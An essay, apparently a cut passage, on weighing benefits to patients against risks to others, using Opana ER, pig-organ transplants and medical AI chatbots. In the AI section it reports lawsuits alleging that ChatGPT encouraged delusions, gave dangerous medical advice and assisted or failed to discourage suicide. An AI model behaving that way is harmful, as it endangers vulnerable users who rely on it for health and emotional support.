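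Endo and FDA could both be right about the facts, because Endo was judging the drug by its effects on patients who followed the label, and FDA by its effects on everyone who used it. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA's commissioner, said the agency would act when an opioid's risks outweighed its benefits, counting its potential for misuse as well as its effects on the intended patients.

FDA could make that judgment largely because the harm had already happened. Investigators traced 536 contacts of the infected patients and tested 468 of them. FDAnews' *FDA Advisory Committees Say Opana ER Benefits No Longer Outweigh Risks* reports that the committees also reviewed three observational studies of abuse before and after the redesign. None of this evidence existed in 2011. Laboratory tests can show whether someone could inject a tablet, but not how many people will do so, whether they will share syringes,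 or whether one of them will have HIV.

These data could not fully separate the effect of Endo's changes to its tablets from other influences on abuse. OxyContin, a rival opioid, had become harder to crush in August 2010, so some people who misused it may have switched to Opana ER. That would have changed patterns of abuse even if Endo had left its tablets alone.

### Patients who lose a drug because of others

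Patients who had done nothing wrong lost access to Opana ER because other people had misused it, which was a real loss for anyone whose severe pain it controlled. Other opioid restrictions have raised similar concerns. *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say* (Olinger, 2026) reports that doctors and patient advocates blame rules against opioid abuse for leaving some people with chronic pain without adequate relief.

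The main reply is that patients had other options. Scrip (2017) reports that some committee members favored removal partly because the drug had no unique benefit. Other long-acting opioids were available. FDA's request covered only the redesigned brand, and generic copies of the original were still on sale that March. Patients therefore lost only whatever relief the redesigned drug gave them beyond what the alternatives could.

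The same correction applies to the people who misused it, since they could switch too. Suppose N patients each lose an amount of relief b by moving to their next-best treatment, and M people who misuse the drug each avoid an amount of harm h, after subtracting the harm from whatever they take instead. Withdrawal does more good than harm when:

M × h > N × b

If another painkiller works as well, b is close to zero, and even a modest reduction in harm is enough to justify withdrawal. But if people who injected Opana ER switch to heroin, h may be close to zero or negative. More than a quarter of those who injected drugs in the Scott County outbreak already used heroin occasionally. FDA had good evidence that injecting Opana ER caused harm, but much less evidence about what people would do without it.

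The reply would fail for a patient whose pain responded only to Opana ER. Some committee members preferred restricted distribution as a compromise. Fewer prescriptions would leave fewer tablets to steal or sell, but limiting who can prescribe the drug controls only who receives a tablet first, and the harm here occurred after tablets had passed to someone else.

Opana ER also served patients with different levels of need. It was approved for moderate as well as severe pain, and doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for milder complaints too. No blood test measures pain, so doctors rely heavily on what patients report. A patient in agony and one with a sore back receive the same tablets, which are equally dangerous to anyone who steals them. The danger to others therefore depends on the total number of tablets in circulation, including those prescribed to the people who needed them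 least.

### Bringing nonpatients into the assessment

Before the Opana ER decision, FDA commissioned a study of opioid regulation from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government. In their 2017 report, the academies urged FDA to consider the drugs' effects on public health, including harm to patients' households and to people who obtain opioids illegally. According to PharmTech's *FDA Publishes Guidance on Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), FDA used the report's recommendations to develop its draft guidance for new opioids.

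That draft, FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), keeps the usual assessment of a drug's effects on patients who follow the label and a comparison with existing painkillers. It adds the risks of misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose, "for both patients and others". In line with the lessons of Opana ER, reviewers of a tablet designed to deter abuse should ask whether it could lead people to switch from snorting to injecting, and whether tampering could lead them to share equipment and spread HIV. Under the draft, companies should look for evidence in surveys, emergency visits, poison-center calls, internet forums and police data.

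The draft gives no rule for how much harm to others should outweigh a given amount of relief. It compares a new opioid's public health effects with those of other available painkillers, but does not mention heroin or illicit fentanyl, which some people might use instead. A new drug need not be better than existing ones to win approval. Public Citizen's *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance for Industry* calls the document "woefully inadequate" because it lists general factors without telling companies what specific data to collect.

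In 2018, Congress confirmed in the SUPPORT Act, a law on the opioid crisis, that FDA may consider misuse and abuse when it weighs the benefits and risks of a controlled substance. FDA's 2023 guidance for all drugs reflects this and allows reviewers to count risks to other people "who may have access to the drug". Pink Sheet's *Beyond Individual Patients* notes that this policy was not strictly new, but that FDA had used it "only grudgingly" before.

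This departs from the model in which a consenting patient accepts a drug's risks in return for its benefits. FDA now weighs benefits to patients against harms to other people, and a large enough benefit can still justify some harm. Most opioids remain on the market on that basis.

### Opioids and their alternatives in 2026

FDA's opioid guidance, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), is still a draft seven years after the first version. The current version is dated May 2026, and FDA invites further comments on it.

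In July 2025, FDA ordered opioid manufacturers to strengthen their labels on the risks of long-term use, after an advisory meeting on two observational studies of addiction and overdose (FDA, 2025). Fierce Healthcare's *FDA requires label changes to all opioid pain meds to clarify risks* reports that the agency also required a new randomized trial of the benefits and risks of long-term treatment. FDA was still seeking evidence on how well opioids work over long periods 19 years after it approved Opana ER for extended use.

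Parker (2026) reports in *Supporting Patients Prescribed Opioids in the Era of "Fentanyl Free America"* that opioid overdose deaths fell by about half between June 2023 and January 2026. But synthetic opioids, mainly illicitly made fentanyl, still account for an estimated 85% to 90% of the deaths, so tighter rules for prescribed tablets can directly prevent only a minority of them.

Better non-opioid drugs would weaken the case for tolerating the risks of opioids, but the unmet need has shrunk much more for acute pain than for chronic pain. In January 2025, FDA approved the non-opioid Journavx for moderate-to-severe acute pain. In the opinion column *New Pain Treatments Are Arriving*, Manney (2026) also points to a newer candidate, LTG-001, but complains that insurers' approval requirements keep patients from new treatments. A drug for pain after surgery does little for someone with years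 of back pain, and Endo tested Opana ER in such patients. According to *FDA Releases Guidance to Promote Nonopioid Alternatives for Chronic Pain*, a 2025 report, about one in five American adults with chronic pain receive opioids, mainly because effective alternatives are lacking.

Opana ER also made regulators' advisers quicker to act on predictions of harm. A later FDA panel voted against Remoxy, another extended-release opioid, after studies showed that people could extract its oxycodone and inject it. Pink Sheet's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* reports that members feared the same public health damage. They had no outbreak linked to Remoxy, but they had Scott County as a precedent. Regulators have no such precedent when a feared catastrophe has never occurred.

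## Pig organ transplants and the risk of a new infection

No transplanted animal organ has started an epidemic, but regulators have guarded against the possibility for almost 30 years. Xenotransplantation means putting living cells or organs from one species into another, and in current human trials the donors are gene-edited pigs. A patient dying of organ failure may gain months or years of life. Regulators fear that an animal virus could adapt to humans inside that patient and spread to people who had no part in the decision. Xenotransplantation comes closer than any other medical case to combining a desperate need with a catastrophic risk to third parties.

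According to eGenesis, a company that breeds donor pigs, more than 800,000 Americans have end-stage kidney disease, but surgeons transplanted only 28,000 kidneys in 2024. Dialysis keeps other patients alive, but 60% of people on it die within five years. United Therapeutics (2026), a rival company, reports that about 8,000 Americans were on the waiting list for a heart in 2023 and that surgeons performed about 4,000 heart transplants.

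### How a pig virus might reach the public

A virus can spread from an animal organ to a transplant patient unusually easily, because surgeons place the tissue directly inside the body and the patient takes drugs that weaken the immune system for as long as the organ stays there. In Frontline's 2001 interview *Norman Daniels, PhD*, Daniels, a medical ethicist, said that a virus harmless to pigs might become dangerous by changing in such a patient or combining with material already in the human body. He pointed out that HIV also descends from an animal virus.

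Breeders can keep pigs free of many infections by raising them in isolation, but not of porcine endogenous retroviruses, because the viruses' genes are part of the pig's own DNA and every piglet inherits them. In 1997 researchers showed that these viruses could infect human cells in the laboratory. The FDA put all pig transplant trials on hold that October so that researchers could develop tests for infection, as Seachrist reported for the news service BioWorld. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* puts the suspension at five months. Before resuming, researchers had to rewrite their consent forms, screen the source animals and monitor recipients.

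The evidence since then is mostly reassuring. Pig retroviruses infected mice with weakened immune systems after the mice received transplanted pig cells, but a 1999 study of 160 people exposed to living pig tissue found no infections. In a November 2026 review, *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation From the Young Investigator Committee*, Eisenson, Seizilles de Mazancourt and colleagues report that nobody has found a case of transmission in the early human transplants either. Still, zero infections in 160 people is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 50.

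### The call for a moratorium

In February 1998, *Nature Medicine* published *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation: Individual benefit versus collective risk*, in which Bach, Fishman, Daniels and colleagues called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation. Fritz Bach was a transplant surgeon who wanted the technique to succeed.

Bach and his coauthors described xenotransplantation as the inverse of immunization. A vaccine exposes each person to a small risk of side effects to protect the population, whereas a pig organ may save one person while putting the population at risk. Seachrist reports that they wanted a public deliberation on whether to go ahead at all, and a national body to regulate the field if the moratorium ended.

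Bach later explained the timing in Frontline's *The Ethical and Social Questions*. He said it was wrong to put people at risk first and open the discussion afterward. Pig organs were not yet ready for patients, so the public could debate them without depriving anyone of a transplant. If the debate began only once the organs worked, it would take place while dying patients were asking for them.

*Nature Medicine* printed replies in April. Sachs, Colvin and colleagues (1998) titled theirs *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium*. Daniel Salomon, a researcher who later chaired an FDA advisory committee on the subject, said at the conference Seachrist covered that he agreed with everything in Bach's paper "except the conclusion". He thought the authors had ignored the public work already done. FDA advisers had said in December 1997 that some trials could proceed while researchers studied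 the danger in animals and in patients already treated.

Salomon's stronger argument, made to Frontline, was that a full ethical debate is premature before anyone knows what the technology can do or how dangerous it is. Regulation that stops a treatment before it has shown any promise also harms future patients. Daniels drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argued that consent has to come before the evidence, because only human trials can show whether the organs work, and those trials expose the public to the risk of infection.

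FDA sided with the critics of the moratorium. It let trials resume one at a time and relied on safeguards to contain the risk.

### Screening, monitoring and stored samples

Safeguards against infection start with the choice and care of the donor animal. According to the bioethicist L. Syd M. Johnson, writing in The Hastings Center's *Xenotransplantation* in January 2022, FDA effectively banned organs from monkeys and apes in 1999 because their viruses pass to humans too easily. Pigs are more distantly related to humans, and companies raise donor herds in closed, guarded facilities and test them for infections. Northwestern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025), from a hospital preparing to transplant pig kidneys, record that the sponsor listed tests for 18 pig pathogens in its technical brochure but claimed more than 40 on its website.

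Screening cannot remove viruses that are part of the pig's DNA, so eGenesis has used gene editing to inactivate them. United Therapeutics' pigs have ten other edits, which mainly reduce rejection and limit the organ's growth.

In a 2001 guideline, the United States Public Health Service calls for monitoring recipients for the rest of their lives and asks them and their intimate contacts not to donate blood. Daniels noted that researchers also expected patients to report every new sexual partner. Johnson adds that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, wanted doctors to watch relatives, partners and medical staff for unexplained illness. At Northwestern, staff who touch the pig kidney must agree to join a surveillance program, which is optional for other staff.

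Hospitals and sponsors must also store samples from the pig and the patient for 50 years. If an unexplained illness appears decades later, investigators can test the samples to find out whether a virus came from the transplant and when it arrived.

Clean herds make infection less likely, monitoring may catch an infection before it spreads, and stored samples help trace one that has already spread. These safeguards are weakest against a virus that nobody knows to look for, because routine tests detect known viruses. Such a virus could spread silently for years, as HIV did, and reach many people before a patient looked ill.

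### A virus that passed the screen

In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland, led by Bartley Griffith, transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into David Bennett, a 57-year-old man with terminal heart failure. The FDA permitted the operation under expanded access, which lets a seriously ill patient receive an unapproved product outside a clinical trial. Bennett lived for two months after the operation.

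About three weeks after the operation, blood tests found DNA from porcine cytomegalovirus, a common pig virus. The donor pig had tested negative. The virus most likely lay dormant in the pig's tissues, where the nasal swabs used for screening could not detect it. It may have contributed to the heart's failure, though doctors could not establish how much.

There is no sign that the virus infected Bennett's own cells or anyone around him, and it is not known to cause disease in people. The case therefore provides little evidence about the chance of an epidemic, but much stronger evidence about screening, because a familiar virus got through in the first operation of its kind even though tests for it existed. Eisenson and colleagues report that researchers are now working to standardize those tests in donor pigs.

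### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Xenotransplantation has since moved from single emergency operations to formal trials meant to support approval. United Therapeutics announced the first transplant in its EXPAND kidney trial in November 2025. Clinical Trials Finder's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the GGTA1 KO Thymokidney* listed a second kidney trial, EXTEND, as recruiting, with a start date of June 2026.

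| Trial | Organ | Planned size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPAND (United Therapeutics) | Kidney from a pig with 10 gene edits | 6 patients, then up to 50 | Under way |
| EXTEND (United Therapeutics) | Kidney with pig thymus tissue, intended to help the immune system accept it | 50 | Recruiting |
| EXPRESS (United Therapeutics) | Heart from a pig with 10 gene edits | Up to 2 patients at first | Cleared by FDA in May 2026 |
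| RESTORE (eGenesis) | Kidney with pig retroviruses inactivated | 33 | Cleared by FDA, expected to start in early 2027 |

The trials add patients slowly. NYU Langone Health's *First Gene-Edited Pig Kidney Transplant Clinical Trial Begins* explains that surgeons in EXPAND had to wait 12 weeks between the first and second transplants, and that an independent committee reviews the data once all six patients have passed 12 weeks. In EXPRESS, FDA will see at least 12 weeks of results from the first heart patient before the second operation. A 12-week pause is well suited to catching rejection or a fast-moving infection, but it would probably miss a slow one. EXPAND therefore has a second stage that lasts for the patient's lifetime, according to Find Trial's *10 GE Xenokidney transplant for people with end-stage kidney disease*.

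Pig kidneys have helped some patients, but the benefit is still modest. One woman kept a pig kidney for 130 days. Her doctors had to reduce her immune-suppressing drugs because of repeated severe infections, and her body then rejected the organ. eGenesis has treated five kidney patients under expanded access since March 2024, and three of them went more than eight months without dialysis. Two later received human kidneys, so a pig organ may be worth having even if it only lasts until a human one becomes available.

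### Adding outsiders to the approval formula

The approval formula used for the ALS drug counted only harm to patients. It compared c1, the loss from approving a treatment that does nothing, with c2, the loss from rejecting one that works. A third term can represent harm to everyone else. The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for any actual transplant.

Suppose each treated patient brings an expected harm E to outsiders, whether or not the treatment works. Approving a useless treatment now costs c1 + E. Approving a working one gains only c2 − E, because the harm to outsiders offsets part of the patient's benefit. The cost ratio c1/c2 becomes (c1 + E)/(c2 − E), and the regulator should approve when the trial's score satisfies:

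z > d/2 + ln((c1 + E)/(c2 − E))/d

As before, the strength of the trial, d, is 2.8, and the prior probability that the treatment works is 50%. Approving a useless treatment does patients a harm of c1 = 1, and rejecting a working one is five times as bad, so c2 = 5.

| Expected harm to outsiders (E) | Cost ratio | Approve if z exceeds | Useless treatments approved | Working treatments rejected | Chance of working needed for approval |
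|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 0.83 | 20.5% | 2.4% | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 3/3 | 1.40 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 5/1 | 1.97 | 2.4% | 20.5% | 5 in 6 |
| 5 or more | Undefined or negative | No score is high enough | None | All | Approval is never justified |

If E is 4, the regulator should hold a treatment for a deadly disease to about the customary 2.5% limit used for all drugs. If E is 5, the harm to outsiders cancels the whole benefit of even a treatment that is certain to work, so a better trial cannot justify approval.

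In this version, a more severe illness still raises c2, provided the treatment can relieve it, and a larger c2 allows a larger E. But a patient can gain at most the rest of one life, while the harm from an epidemic has no comparable limit.

Suppose a useless transplant shortens the patient's life by one year, a working one adds five, and an epidemic would kill a million people who would each have lived another 40 years. If the chance of starting the epidemic is 1 in 20 million per transplant, E is 2. At 1 in 10 million E is 4, and at 1 in 8 million it reaches 5, where approval is never justified. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart, but the choice between moderate caution and outright refusal depends on them. Ruling out a 1-in-8-million risk just by counting transplants that caused no epidemic would take about 24 million of them.

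Researchers can estimate the risk better by breaking it into steps, since a virus must infect the patient, spread to others and escape control. The study of 160 patients helps them estimate the first step. If as many as 1 in 50 recipients might become infected, the chance that an infection grows into the imagined epidemic would have to stay below roughly 1 in 150,000 to keep E under 5. Epidemiologists can study that chance through the biology of the virus and the speed of contact tracing, but only for a virus they already know.

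The formula also makes simplifications that err in opposite directions. A working organ stays in the body for years while a failed one is removed, so success may create more risk to outsiders than failure does. But early patients also teach doctors how to treat later ones, a benefit to outsiders that E leaves out. This benefit is the best argument for running a small trial even when the case for general approval is weak. A small trial makes an epidemic less likely, though it would not make one milder.

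### Consent by the patient, exposure of the public

A patient who agrees to a pig heart can accept the chance that it will fail, which c1 represents, but has no authority to accept E on the neighbors' behalf. Daniels worried that a dying person deciding whether to live must also weigh an unknown danger to family members, though he did not think it irrational for such a person to take a great risk.

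Surveys suggest that need changes how much risk people will accept. Eisenson and colleagues describe one survey of 522 American kidney patients in which urgency of need influenced willingness to join a trial more than any other factor. The FDA's rule for dangerous drugs relies on this preference. But when the risk is infectious, the people most willing to go ahead also have the most to gain from discounting the danger to others.

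Consent creates a second problem after the operation, because research subjects normally have the right to withdraw at any time. Withdrawal from an ordinary trial only means losing some data, but a pig-organ recipient who stops attending tests may leave an infection undetected. Johnson argues that compulsory lifelong surveillance effectively takes away the right to withdraw. Daniels thought it reasonable to ask for the commitment but saw no legal way to enforce it. *Xeno kidney*, a 2026 review, still lists withdrawal from long-term monitoring among the unresolved questions.

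Sponsors respond to the risk to outsiders partly by choosing patients who seem likely to cooperate, so the sickest patient is not always the best candidate. EXPRESS excludes people whose history of ignoring medical advice might keep them from meeting the demands of xenotransplantation. This also protects the patient, since missing a few doses of medicine can destroy an organ. Bennett had been refused a human heart partly because of such a history, so EXPRESS might have turned him away too.

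At the 1998 conference, the ethicist Harold Vanderpool raised the possibility of seeking informed consent from a patient's close contacts and medical staff. Nobody can get consent from every stranger a contact might infect, and requiring it from everyone at risk would forbid driving as well as xenotransplantation. The transplant researcher David Cooper told Frontline that official committees that include lay members would have to represent the public.

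How well they do so is open to doubt. Bach complained that the FDA's open hearings suited only people who knew about them and could afford to travel to Maryland. Northwestern's biosafety committee had two local members from outside the university and publicly announced its December 2025 meeting, but it received no comments and approved the pig kidney trial in under half an hour.

A German experiment came closer to what Bach had wanted. *Xenotransplantation challenges us as a society* (Kögel and Marckmann, 2020) describes a conference at which ordinary citizens studied the subject over three weekends. The citizens concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but called for strict regulation. An American survey of 5,008 people, also described by Eisenson and colleagues, found that more than half would choose a pig organ over continued waiting if it worked as well as a human one. Respondents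 were imagining themselves as patients, so their answers don't show whether they would accept the risk from somebody else's transplant.

Even a well-informed national vote would leave out most of the people at risk, because viruses cross borders and the FDA answers only to Americans. The World Health Organization held meetings in 2025 to develop international guidance.

### Acting when nobody can estimate the risk

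When E is unknown, a regulator can start by asking how large it would have to be to change the decision. If that threshold is far above anything experts consider plausible, the regulator doesn't need an exact estimate. If the threshold falls inside the range experts dispute, as in the illustration above, measuring the benefit to patients more accurately will not settle the decision.

In *Xenotransplantation*, Gunkel takes the strict view that if researchers cannot adequately minimize the risk of animal-borne disease, this alone is a decisive reason to halt the research. But no amount of testing brings the risk to zero, so it is hard to say what counts as adequate. In 2001, Cooper could say that delay did patients no harm because the organs did not yet work. Now that some do, a moratorium would deprive identifiable people of months off dialysis and perhaps of a route to a human kidney.

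Regulators can reduce a risk without knowing its size. Inactivating the pig's retroviruses is attractive because it protects people even if patients break their promises, though it does nothing about other viruses. FDA can also act on early warnings. In 1997 it stopped the trials because of an experiment in laboratory dishes, before any patient was known to be infected. With Opana ER, by contrast, a laboratory test had suggested the danger of injection years before the outbreak, but FDA acted against the drug only after the outbreak. It would be sensible to pause trials again if even one recipient had a retrovirus infection, even if that patient felt well.

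The harder decision comes when the trials succeed. According to an account quoted in Clinical Leader (2026), eGenesis first expected to treat only people with few options, but widened its criteria to cover about two-thirds of the kidney waiting list after the first operations went well. This is sound reasoning for the patients, because a safer operation makes sense for people who are less ill. But less ill patients have less to gain, while the expected harm to outsiders from each transplant stays the same and the total grows with every operation. Eisenson and colleagues conclude that infection does not appear to be a primary barrier at present. They cite a worldwide inventory of human xenotransplants, which contained 58 entries in February 2025.

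## ChatGPT and medical AI: approving a product or approving a use

A pig kidney has only one surgical use, so a regulator knows whose need to weigh against the risk. But OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than a billion users, who ask it about chest pain, tax returns, homework and birthday poems. To scale acceptable risk to need, a regulator could either judge ChatGPT as a whole, adding up all its uses, or approve one use at a time, much as FDA approves a drug for one indication. FDA and Utah are both working out how to oversee medical AI according to its use.

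### What people do with a chatbot

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both use software to sort users' conversations by topic. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes the most common uses of ChatGPT, and The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* gives the share about health. The ChatGPT figures for work, study and companionship date from 2025. United Nations University summarizes the figures for study, and Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* summarizes the figures for companionship. Anthropic published a breakdown of Claude's uses in March (Anthropic, 2026) and added more detail in June (Anthropic, 2026).

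| Use | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Health | More than 5% of messages | Medical questions increase on weekends |
| Work | Under 30% of messages | About 46% of conversations in February 2026 |
| Study | Tutoring is about 10% of messages | 12% of conversations in February 2026, down from 19% in November 2025 |
| Companionship | Under 2% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection | Requests for emotional support increase on weekends |
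| Amusement | Images and other multimedia, for any purpose, are 7.8% of messages | Personal creative writing is mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry |

The rows overlap, since a nurse who asks about a dose is asking about both health and work. They are also incomplete, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI warns that this probably understates business and technical use.

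The mix of uses also changes with the day and the hour. Anthropic found that personal conversations make up around 35% of Claude chats on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Requests for recipes peak at about 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. Individuals also vary in what they use it for. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who had been on ChatGPT for six months had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A regulator therefore can't divide the public into patients and hobbyists, because most users are probably both at different times.

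### Why usage data don't measure need

Drug regulators judge need by how serious a problem is and what else the person could do about it, but usage data record only the topic. A message about health may concern a rash or a stroke, and someone who asks for sleep advice at 5 a.m. may have a new baby or severe depression.

The closest thing to evidence of unmet need is geographic. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that in late 2025 OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. United Nations University put ChatGPT's total traffic in 2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day. If 5% of those concerned health, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the roughly 875 million health messages a week came from American hospital deserts. The count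 includes people who live far from a hospital but only want to know whether a mole looks normal, and it misses remote places in other countries and city dwellers who can't afford a doctor.

Heavy use doesn't prove benefit either. ALS patients were eager to take AMX0035, and it didn't help them.

### Measured and promised benefits

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

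These gaps are large, and the one on typical cases matters more for most patients. But drug regulators would call a correct diagnosis in a simulation a surrogate endpoint. It should predict better health, but the study didn't measure patients' health. MAI-DxO could also order tests, whereas someone who describes chest pain to ChatGPT at home has no blood results and may leave out an important detail. And specialists, who would normally take over the hardest cases, might have done better than generalists.

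Evidence that AI raises productivity is weaker for companies and the whole economy than for individual users. In Anthropic's December 2025 interviews, 81,000 Claude users reported large gains, but they had chosen to use the product and were estimating their own improvement. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The users may still be right about their own gains, since an hour saved on a report does not always become an hour of extra output. A regulator could conclude from this evidence that AI has some benefit at work, but would struggle to say how much.

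The evidence of harm to users comes largely from lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

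Even if the states prove every allegation, the cases won't show how often such harm occurs, because they cover only people who were injured. Researchers could estimate how often ketoconazole injures the liver because they counted everyone who took the drug. A low rate would still matter at ChatGPT's scale. Two percent of its 2.5 billion daily messages, or 50 million, are about relationships and personal reflection. If one in a million of those contributed to a serious injury, there would be up to 50 injuries a day.

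The promises made for medical AI go much further than any of these measurements. FDA itself writes in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that such devices hold "transformative promise for patient care". That promise may justify a trial, but in drug regulation it would not count as a benefit until someone had run one.

### Averaging grave and trivial uses

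Suppose 5% of a chatbot's uses are worth 100 units of benefit each, the other 95% are worth 1, and every use carries an expected harm of 4. The numbers are invented. For 100 uses, the totals are:

| | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 high-need uses | 500 | 20 | +480 |
| 95 low-need uses | 95 | 380 | −285 |
| All 100 uses | 595 | 400 | +195 |

The product as a whole passes, with an average net benefit of 1.95 per use, although 95 of the 100 uses do more harm than good. If the regulator could allow only the high-need uses, the net benefit would rise to 4.8 when averaged over the original 100 uses.

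Whether the whole product passes also depends on the mix of uses. If p is the share of uses that are high-need, the net benefit per use is 100p + (1 − p) − 4, or 99p − 3, so the product passes when p is above about 3%. If millions of new users came for recipes and the share fell from 5% to 2%, the unchanged model would fail by about 1 unit per use. A company could also get a harmful entertainment product approved by adding a medical service to it. Approval by use avoids both problems, because the verdict on each use doesn't depend on how many people choose it.

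Real filters make mistakes. If a filter lets through a fraction s of high-need uses and a fraction f of low-need ones, the net benefit per original use is:

4.8s − 2.85f

With no filter, both fractions are 1 and the result is 1.95. A filter that blocks every low-need use and 60% of high-need uses yields 1.92, slightly worse than no filter. Even a perfect filter isn't worth having if the burden of checking people's purposes, including money, delay and lost privacy, exceeds 2.85 per attempted use.

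The calculation also assumes that each use causes its own harm. But some harm may come from the model being available at all, for instance if thieves could copy it. Suppose all the harm is of this kind and stays at 4 per original use whatever ordinary users do. Once the model is released, banning the low-need uses, such as birthday poems, removes 0.95 of benefit and no harm, so the net falls from 1.95 to 1.

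A regulator has no reason to stop a trivial use, such as a request for a recipe, if it carries a harm of 0.5 and a benefit of 1. The uses worth restricting are those whose harm is high compared with their benefit. Some of these, such as amateur advice on stopping a medicine, look serious and helpful to the person asking.

### Off-label use without a doctor

Approving drugs by use doesn't fully control how they are used either, because doctors may prescribe a drug for purposes not on its label, known as off-label use. Off-label use led to the death of the ketoconazole patient with a nail infection, but it helps others, particularly people with rare conditions for which no company will pay for a trial.

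Off-label prescribing is tolerable partly because a trained doctor decides whether to use the drug. The doctor examines the patient, knows what the label warns about, and can lose a license for recklessness. A chatbot's user decides alone, often without knowing that the decision is medical. A conversation about diet can turn into one about insulin in a few messages, and no prescription marks the point where the use changed.

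Software could try to detect that point. OpenAI already sorts messages into 53 categories for its research, so a company could block or redirect some topics. Need would be much harder to detect than topic, because users can claim any emergency and the company can't examine them. Strict enforcement would also prevent beneficial off-label uses. A parent trying to understand a child's rare disease would have to wait for a company to win approval for that purpose, and perhaps no company would find it worth applying.

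### FDA's grid for medical AI

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. FDA asks 26 questions in the paper, with comments due by October 19. The paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change, and FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

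FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as the paper puts it in a passage quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices onto the market. The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One side measures how independently the software acts, from offering information to taking action with no clinician involved. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. FDA's own examples include these:

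| | Milder consequences if wrong | Graver consequences if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Software acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

FDA would want more evidence for functions that rank as riskier on the grid. It would judge software by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't change how it judges a chatbot that urges someone to change a dose. Functions for patients may rank as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize an error, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

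Severity works here in the opposite direction from the drug rule. FDA tolerates more risk from a drug for a grave disease because the patient has so much to gain. On the grid, a grave condition counts against the software because the patient has so much to lose from a wrong answer. Both can make sense. Suppose a tool is right with probability a, the patient's next-best option is right with probability b, and a right answer is worth L more to the patient than a wrong one. The expected gain from using the tool is:

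(a − b) × L

A more serious condition raises L, which makes a gain or a loss larger but can't turn one into the other. If Microsoft's results for typical emergencies held in real clinics, a patient who switched to the AI from a generalist would gain 0.33L, while one who switched from a specialist team that was right 90% of the time would lose 0.10L.

FDA's grid has an axis for L but none for b, so a chest-pain tool would get the same position whether its users lived beside a hospital or three hours from one. FDA could still consider users' alternatives when weighing a finished device's benefits and risks, and would have to do so to scale its risk tolerance to need.

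### Accepting doubt in exchange for monitoring

The paper's boldest idea is that FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it closely once it is on sale. The company might periodically rerun its original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

Before that, FDA suggests testing a device somewhat as medicine tests a new doctor. The company would first run the device through large sets of test cases covering ten areas, including medical knowledge, handling doubt, and recognizing emergencies. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure, just as missing a heart attack would. Some devices would then face tests closer to real care, such as running alongside clinicians who don't see their output, or a prospective study with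 patients, which FDA doesn't think every device needs.

Innolitics strongly favors shifting the burden from studies before sale to monitoring afterward. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. This argument is stronger for AI than for a pill because an AI supplier may update its model every few weeks, while a pill's chemistry stays the same. Innolitics openly acknowledges that the change would save its clients money before they had earned any revenue.

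Accelerated drug approval also accepts more uncertainty in exchange for later evidence, but only for serious conditions. FDA's new idea would accept more uncertainty if the product is monitored, so a device for a minor complaint could presumably qualify. That may be reasonable if errors are mild and quickly noticed. The case is weaker for a tool that advises people with chest pain, because monitoring finds the error after a patient has acted on it. Reviewing samples of conversations also lacks a control group, so it can show that clinicians agreed with the software, but not whether patients did better than they would have without it.

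According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to its three existing device classes, or which AI functions count as medical devices at all. The last gap could matter most, because a startup with a narrow diabetes adviser may need years of evidence while its customers keep asking ChatGPT about insulin.

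### Utah's prescribing pilots

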